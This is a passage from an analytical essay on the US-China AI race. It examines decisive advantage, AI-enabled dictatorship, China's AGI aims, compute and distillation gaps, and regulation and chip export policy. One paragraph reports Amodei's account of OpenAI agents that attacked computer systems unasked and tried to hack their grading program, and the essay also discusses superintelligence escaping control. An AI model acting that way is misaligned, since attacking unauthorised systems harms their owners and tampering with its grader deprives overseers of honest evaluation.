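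The chances might not be independent, though. A cyberattack on the command system could disable every submarine at once, and Amodei worries about this kind of shared weakness. Rendall and colleagues also point out that people trying to guess whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to be wary of relying on deterrence, and an equally good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that the contest "would simply be no contest".

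Theft could eliminate the lead before anyone used it. Aschenbrenner thought security at the American companies was so poor in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate them. In his view, a spy could pass on the essential algorithms in an hour-long call, and a stolen copy of an AI that does research would let China start its own rapid self-improvement. He presents this as a reason to protect the companies better, but it also weakens his claim that coming first is decisive, since a lead that can be stolen may not last. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with one eleventh of the computing power, it could run roughly one eleventh as many copies.

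Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders even without stolen weights. In May 2026, after three and a half years of export controls, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It said Chinese companies had kept up through their own talent, loopholes in the chip rules and large-scale distillation. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. If an American company kept its best system for its own research, rivals couldn't distill it and might fall behind much faster than they have so far.

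The leader would also need time to put its inventions to use. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability for targeting, hacking or drone swarms in "weeks, not years". In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding traces that figure to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, but he argues that people have exaggerated AI's role in the drones there. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that a better model does not mine minerals, build aircraft or train soldiers. He thinks a lead matters only when it lets one side do something the other can't counter.

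Software is different, because a user can copy it in minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. That month the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in the whole of 2025. Ding compares AI with electricity, which took decades to spread, but AI for this kind of work seems to spread much faster. A lead can also help the defence, since Firefox's developers could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Ding notes that much of the browser maker's software was already fairly well protected, and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic answers that a Chinese company might have built such a model first, and that the Chinese government would then have had it before anyone else. Ding concedes that this argument has some merit, because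 China has rules on reporting software flaws to the state, although it is unclear whether they cover AI developers.

A country able to dominate its rivals might choose not to. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States can either frighten China into accepting American rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires China to wait while its position gets worse. They doubt that either power would start a war over a technology whose effects nobody has yet seen, but think one might if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start.

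Premise 1 is therefore plausible but much less certain than its advocates suggest. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI speeds up AI research, and the Firefox case suggests that a lead in hacking could matter within weeks. But there is no comparable evidence that a lead of several months would let a country disarm a nuclear power. That would probably take a much longer lead or a much faster acceleration than any seen so far.

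### A dictatorship that never ends

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officers can stage a coup, and police can ignore dissent. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that AI will end this dependence. Robot soldiers and police could obey one person completely, while AI systems checked every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Amodei imagines a system that reads all of the world's electronic messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. He also fears personal AI assistants that get to know their users over years and gradually shape their opinions.

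Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because China combines AI second only to America's with an autocratic government and a working high-tech surveillance system, which it has already used against the Uyghurs. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and thinks societies find out by experimenting, competing and correcting their mistakes. He argues that a regime no one could remove would end that process, whatever its values.

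The claim that an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent is much stronger than the claim that it would be severe. Dictatorships have ended through coups, uprisings, lost wars, economic failure and succession disputes. Obedient machines would make coups and uprisings far harder, but the leader would still grow old, and a stronger foreign country could still defeat the regime. To be safe from foreign enemies, the regime would have to dominate them. The fear of permanent rule over the whole world therefore depends on premise 1, that the first builder of superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. Anyone who doubts that premise has less reason to fear a permanent dictatorship. Amodei replies that the world could instead divide into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, none able to conquer the others but each secure against its own people.

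Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and that it may come about in China by default. This is a difficulty for the race argument, because Beijing doesn't need the world's best AI to watch its own citizens, so an American lead would not by itself protect them. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, they would remain under the Party's rule and Washington would promise not to interfere. Amodei's plan offers them more, because his coalition would restrict the power of autocracies and try to limit their abuses, but it also gives the Party a stronger reason to resist.

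An American win could more plausibly prevent China from dominating other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad, and that the proper test is whether it is aggressive. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Party intends, but he points to its treatment of Hong Kong and its aim of taking Taiwan, by force if necessary. Neither case shows a desire to rule the world. Still, a government's foreign policy while it has strong rivals is a poor guide to what it would do without them, so other countries have reason to be cautious about both China and the United States.

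### Whether American control would be safer

AI that could protect a dictator in Beijing would protect one in Washington just as well. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Amodei takes this danger seriously, ranking democracies with advanced AI second on his list of threats, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies like his own.

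The usual reply is that the American system divides power. A president faces courts, Congress, elections, state governments and a free press, while the Communist Party controls the courts and allows no opposition to compete for power. This difference makes premise 2 reasonable as a judgement about the two systems as they stand. But most of these protections depend on people carrying them out. A court order restrains an army because officers obey it, and a drone army might need only a few people to run it. Amodei acknowledges that AI could get around such safeguards and that some democracies are already letting them weaken.

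The law also has gaps. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks the government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating it. Until now nobody could listen to that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out each speaker's loyalties. He therefore wants new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, along with a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. For autonomous weapons, he suggests oversight from branches of government other than the executive. These restraints would strengthen the case for American control considerably, but they are still only proposals, and people who argue for racing usually write as if they were already in place.

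How safe an American victory would be depends partly on how the United States wins. Several competing companies now build its most capable models, and no single person controls them all. A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would combine that work under the executive branch, removing one of the checks that make American control preferable. Aschenbrenner trusts in "the wisdom of the Framers", but he also proposed that the government take over the leading AI companies. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and a plan that relies on a democratic alliance to use its power well depends heavily on the political forecasts.

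This argument assumes that the AI will do what its owners want. A superintelligence that pursued its own goals would serve neither government, so it would matter little which one had built it. Suppose, for illustration, that an obedient superintelligence would have a 50% chance of leading to permanent dictatorship if China built it first and a 10% chance if the United States did. An American win would then lower the risk by 40 percentage points. If there were an even chance that the first superintelligence would obey nobody, the benefit would fall to 20 points.

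Amodei also writes, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects will run risks of losing control "that US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei's essay also describes a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. He says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will remain an obedient weapon of the state. Both dangers could be real, because early systems could be obedient and later ones uncontrollable. But Amodei's own evidence makes it hard to treat loss of control as mainly a Chinese problem.

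In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark goes further and argues that the entente strategy would harm American security whatever one thinks of the two political systems. Someone who accepts premise 2 and much prefers an American superintelligence to a Chinese one can still agree with him, because premise 2 ranks two outcomes in which people stay in control of the AI. It gives no reason to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

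## Whether China is running the same race, and how far behind it is

People who want the United States to race answer Tegmark that China will build a superintelligence first if Americans wait until they know how to control one. This answer relies on premise 3, which combines a claim about China's aims with one about its abilities. The evidence about its aims is mostly plans, speeches and spending. Its abilities are easier to measure, but not as precisely as the figures in public debate suggest.

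### What Beijing has asked for

The fullest official account of Chinese AI policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ Initiative. The State Council wants to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, everyday welfare, government and international cooperation. Its examples include crop breeding, elderly care, disaster warnings and official paperwork. It expects adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

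The 90 per cent target is vaguer than it sounds. The State Council never explains whether the percentage refers to people, firms or machines, and it counts phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI in them as smart devices. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI*, nevertheless takes the target to mean AI across 90 per cent of the economy.

The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The State Council does promise support for new model designs, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would be useful to a country racing towards AGI, but it lists them near the end, as basic support for the six fields.

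China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor. General AI appears in only one sentence, where the planners first encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies, and then encourage exploring paths towards general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

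Whether the planners meant AGI at all depends on how the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. It can mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work or simply AI with many uses, and it has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a LessWrong post, first argued that half a sentence in a 140-page document showed the planners had not grasped what AGI would mean. A later addition to the post says that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on a five-year plan's priorities, so the phrase might attract money in a way the 2017 document had not. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, notes that the government's one-year work report for 2026 leaves AGI out, and infers that Beijing considers it worth exploring but not urgent. Under brain science, the planners also propose to build a "brain-inspired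 general intelligence system", again without a date.

Observers describe the plan's tone differently. Caixin Global (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" about AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a pledge of "extraordinary measures". That pledge covers a list that includes chips, machine tools and basic software but not AI itself. Chorzempa points to phrases elsewhere in the plan about "fierce international competition" and winning the strategic initiative, which remind him of the American action plan of 2025. So China is clearly competing, but mostly over industry, self-reliance and adoption.

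Chinese officials also tend to describe AI as a tool for the whole economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning body, has compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, Transformer reports. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* similarly interprets the five-year plan as putting wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. But Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, thinks that for Beijing AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology. The comparison with electricity doesn't prove that China's aims are modest either, because a government that expects AI to matter as much as electricity did has good reason to want to lead in it.

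### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, made the best-known case against premise 3 in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In his view, the picture of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that Beijing is already trying to reach that point first, and he fears that governments could make the story true by acting on it.

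Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably an inadequate one. They found no sign of the investment that a Chinese Manhattan Project would need. They also wrote that after Z.ai and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones, Beijing put more effort into adoption, through the AI+ Initiative, instead of gathering the best researchers and chips into one programme, as a government racing to AGI might have done. They concluded that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

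Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. According to the article, the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", which are efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry. Priorities that come from a shortage of chips could change if chips became plentiful.

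Some prominent Chinese scientists also expect AGI to come by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, China's work on robots is also work on AGI, and comparing only language models leaves out part of its effort.

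This case has weaknesses. The Transformer article draws heavily on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for his thesis. Showing who spread a story also doesn't show that it is false. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The episode is a good reason to distrust companies that want public money, but it is weak evidence about what China is doing nearly a decade later.

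### Company ambitions, state money and the events of 2026

Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said so, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025, Wu described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The next month, NBC News reported that some Americans had begun to notice such talk. Rendall and colleagues cite the article as a counterpoint to their own view.

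The talk has since become more specific. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which fits most of them better than it fits Wu.

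Some Chinese companies are therefore pursuing AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is stronger as a claim about the Chinese state, but the American drive towards AGI also comes mainly from private companies, and some of the Trump administration's advisers have doubted that AGI is near. If company ambitions are evidence that the United States is racing, they should also be evidence that China is.

The Chinese state also helps these companies. Charles Sun, writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. In the same forum, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, notes that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025, though that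 total covers all kinds of technology. Sun judges that the state shapes the market but does not order firms to build particular models.

Beijing has also become protective of its researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal confidential information or be detained as bargaining chips. China would have reason to take these precautions whether it was racing for AGI or just protecting a valuable industry. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military.

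In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, reads his attendance as a sign that Beijing is turning AI from a technology priority into a central part of its geopolitical strategy. Two months later China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China". VandeHei concluded that the Party worries more about AI turning people against the regime than about AI escaping human control.

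In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, complicated that conclusion by warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on such risks in so authoritative an outlet. The article didn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in 2025 that most advisers in Beijing did not see rapid AGI as a serious prospect, and that claim is harder to maintain now that *Qiushi* has discussed an intelligence explosion. A government that takes the possibility seriously might become more cautious or decide that it has to reach it first.

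### What a secret programme would leave behind

China's published plans don't rule out a secret effort to build AGI first. The Soviet Union hid its attempt to land people on the moon, and a government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have good reason to hide its work on it. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

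How much Beijing could hide depends on what AGI requires. If it takes hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, outsiders should be able to see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images. They might also notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. Chinese AI companies still release many papers and model weights.

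A small team looking for a better algorithm would be much easier to hide. Intentions can also change faster than a plan that runs until 2030. On the public evidence, the Chinese state supports AI broadly, leaves the pursuit of AGI mostly to companies, and has not staked its strategy on reaching AGI first. That is enough to reject confident claims of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but one could still begin.

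### About half a year behind, with far fewer chips

Analysts usually express the gap between the two countries in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find when an American model first reached that score. VandeHei, citing the think tank CSIS, puts the Chinese lag at about half a year and describes this as the consensus of most experts Axios consults. He also warns that no measure of the gap is fully reliable and that every new model changes the estimates. Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May 2026 of several months or more.

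A count of strong models also suggests that China is a close second. On 10 March 2026, seven of the 28 models at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, came from Chinese developers, according to Caixin Global.

These measures cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American company keeps a stronger model for itself or for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the true gap is wider than the published scores suggest. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for publicly available models, but quite possibly too low for the companies' best internal systems.

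The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that it had only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). If both ran at the same efficiency, a training run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

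The two sites are only part of each country's computing power, and China can spread its work across many. Kendra Schaefer, another DigiChina contributor, describes plans to link data centres into a national network and send work to those with spare capacity. Local governments had built many of them without enough demand or a suitable power supply. Pooling them should help companies that want to run finished models. It is less useful for training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

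Electricity is not China's main obstacle. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Cheap power makes less efficient chips easier to tolerate, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, as Epoch AI notes, and more power stations won't change that.

Chinese chips are nonetheless in large-scale use. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design, according to Sun. It is easier to use a new chip for answering users' questions than for training a frontier model, because answering questions divides into many small tasks. But using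 Huawei chips to answer questions can free scarcer Nvidia chips for training.

American companies also invest far more in AI than Chinese ones. Z.ai had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, Transformer reports. That comparison somewhat overstates the American lead, because China's biggest technology companies pay for AI out of their own revenue. In February 2025 Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is still less than $20 billion a year, whereas American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

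China could get to AGI first if a new method needed much less computing power, if it obtained an American system at the last moment, or if the Americans stopped for long enough. Otherwise, China is more likely to keep following than to overtake, because it is half a year behind and has far fewer chips.

### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers may have stayed so close on so little money by being unusually efficient, or by learning from American models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies took the second view in public. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*

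Reuters explained in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

The question for premise 3 is how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the official's view supports a complaint against China and the developers have reputations to protect. It is easier to believe that distillation is one factor among several, because a company still needs skilled engineers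 and a strong base model to make good use of another model's answers, and DeepSeek's published work on running large models cheaply can't all have come from imitation.

The answer also affects how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and American progress stops. If they can keep their present pace without new American models to learn from, they will catch up in six months. At half that pace, they will need a year. Officials who blame distillation for China's progress are therefore also implying, perhaps without noticing, that the United States could slow down for longer before losing its lead.

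### What a lead is worth if others can copy it

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. If it stands by while China catches up, it will have taken on all the risk and expense of the race for a temporary advantage. Aschenbrenner at least proposes using the lead to force a settlement on China. Supporters of racing who find that plan unrealistic need another use for the lead.

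For a business, even a six-month lead can be valuable, because customers will pay more for the best model while it has no equal. For a government, the value depends on whether it can use those months to do something that still matters after rivals catch up, such as repairing the country's software before they can attack it, rather than just holding a higher ranking.

An American company could protect its lead from distillation by keeping its best model to itself. It would then lose sales that help pay for its chips, and American businesses and hospitals would have to use weaker models. Protecting its lead in capability this way would mean giving up some of its lead in adoption, and Beijing's published plans are mostly about adoption.

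## What policies follow from the race framing

An American company that withholds its best model and one that sells it worldwide can both claim to be helping the United States win. In government policy, people have likewise cited the race with China as a reason both to regulate AI companies and to leave them alone, and both to deny China advanced chips and to sell it more of them. Premise 4 of the race argument, that policy built on the race framing makes an American win more likely, is incomplete. The framing sets winning as the goal, but someone still has to show which contest matters and what would help the United States win it.

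### From SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

The best-known fight over regulation concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it is hard to know how much the warnings about China influenced his decision.

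In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that America should beat China through innovation, without "European-style regulations". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A Senate committee then made compliance a condition for states to receive broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

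The White House asked companies what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer procedural barriers to using AI, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly. In the finished plan, the administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI, especially for the military. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money.

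Technology companies had used the same argument long before ChatGPT, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has documented. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook. In 2021 an industry lobby group called a set of antitrust bills a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. The next year a US Chamber of Commerce executive cited the race as a reason to oppose a federal privacy bill. Opponents of safety tests, antitrust law and privacy law have all used this argument, so it can't depend much on what any of those measures contains.

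### Whether lighter rules would help America win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute the race metaphor, but he rejects three assumptions behind supporters' claim that deregulation would bring security: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer.

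He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That is good evidence that rivals soon match any particular model, but the leader can still keep a lead of about half a year.

Companies' main complaint about AI regulation is that state laws differ, so a firm operating in fifty states could in principle face fifty sets of rules. So far, however, the main state laws on frontier AI are similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that all three would require large developers to publish safety and security protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

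The laws do differ in detail. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days. A company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, but it has more work to do when the laws define an incident differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found several such differences between the two state laws and a federal draft. The draft also set its own revenue threshold for deciding which developers to cover. These differences mean extra legal work, but state laws would conflict only if one required something another prohibited.

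Suppose a developer with a $5 billion budget hired fifty people at $400,000 a year each to deal with state laws. It would spend $20 million, or 0.4 per cent of its budget. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one. Even if regulation used up 5 per cent of the American companies' resources, that advantage would still be 9.5 to one. Liability for accidents could cost much more than paperwork, because nobody can predict the size of the damages.

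Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This supports his view only modestly, because most polluting industries were not trying to keep a six-month lead. For frontier AI, delay probably matters more than expense. A month of compulsory testing before public release costs a company sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. If the researchers also have to wait, the lead shrinks by a month. A month's wait for each of three model generations would halve a six-month lead, assuming China kept its pace. The claim that delay forfeits the lead is therefore a serious objection to some rules, but a very weak one to a duty to publish a safety plan.

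China's AI rules weaken the argument that America must deregulate to keep up. In July 2023 Beijing issued measures for generative AI services that require security assessments, filings about algorithms and controls on content. AI Now adds that China has passed data protection laws and taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules were in force. They might have done even better without them, and Beijing seems to have thought so, because it dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from the draft measures. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks that China's lenient enforcement gives its companies a short-term advantage. The measures also apply only to services for the public, so they leave companies' internal research largely unrestricted. China's example therefore disproves the claim that American companies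 face a rival without rules, but it doesn't show that testing a company's internal models would impose little burden.

Abiri also objects that racing without safeguards makes everyone less safe, which would make deregulation a mistake even if it preserved the lead.

### Denying chips or selling them

Export controls are also regulation, and they stop American companies from selling their best products in one of the world's largest markets. Nvidia has called them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic favors withholding it as the way to win.

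The case for denying China advanced chips begins with the computing power needed to train frontier models. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, writes in *Why America Wins* that "it all comes down to compute". Washington can limit China's supply because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the best chips, depends on American and allied equipment. The forecasters admit that China obtained many chips through loopholes and smuggling, but think the controls still reduced its total. At a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He would gain from an end to the bans, but a company that wants to impress investors also has reason to play down such an obstacle, so his remark deserves some weight.

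David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued for selling American chips to China. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on them than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. Developers write much of their software with Nvidia's tools, and changing to Huawei's takes time and money. Each sale also gives Nvidia revenue for research and may deprive Huawei of a customer. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it.

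The effect of selling American chips to China depends largely on whether they would replace Chinese chips or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want three million advanced chips a year and Chinese factories can make one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, they have two million, and Huawei still sells everything it can make. Nvidia would start to take customers from Huawei only if total supply came close to demand. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so for now American sales probably add to China's computing power much more than they weaken its chipmakers. The Chinese government also wants a domestic chip industry regardless of what the US allows to be sold. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, which suggests they see dependence as a danger too.

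The two sides also disagree about timing. People who expect AGI within two years care most about how many chips China has during those years, while people who expect decades of gradual adoption care more about whose chips and software the world will use in the 2030s. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", according to Transformer, and an administration that believed him had much less reason to withhold chips from China. Progress in 2026 has made his view far harder to defend and strengthened the case for withholding them.

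### How chip policy changed from 2022 to 2026

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo says the early policy had an offensive half, helping American companies pursue AGI, and a defensive half, slowing China down. The October 2022 chip controls were the defensive half. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek used it for V3 and R1, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department banned the H800 in October 2023 and tightened the rules again in 2024. R1 is therefore weaker evidence against chip controls than many people took it to be in January 2025, because DeepSeek built it with chips the original rules allowed.

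Just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world. Trump's Commerce Department declined to enforce it. The new administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and arranged in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25 per cent. Neither the argument for selling the chips nor the argument against it explains that charge very well. If the chips help China overtake the United States, a payment to the Treasury doesn't undo the harm, and if sales keep China dependent on the chips, the charge makes that dependence more expensive. Rendall and colleagues note that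 chip controls have been repeatedly loosened and see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

The Commerce Department made the next large change in November 2026, when it issued a new rule as Trump left for Shenzhen. Data centres anywhere now need an American licence to provide large volumes of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences for the chips themselves because Washington thinks these buyers are more likely to pass them on to China. Beijing accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures.

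Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The department also formally withdrew the unenforced Biden rule. In the nearly two years before the withdrawal, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

This change does not seem to have come from a new theory of the race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article based on CNN's reporting. Huang later told Congress he did not know of any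 diversion. The administration was also divided, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued. Reuters reports that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology just before a summit, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining move.

### Who promotes the race, and what they gain

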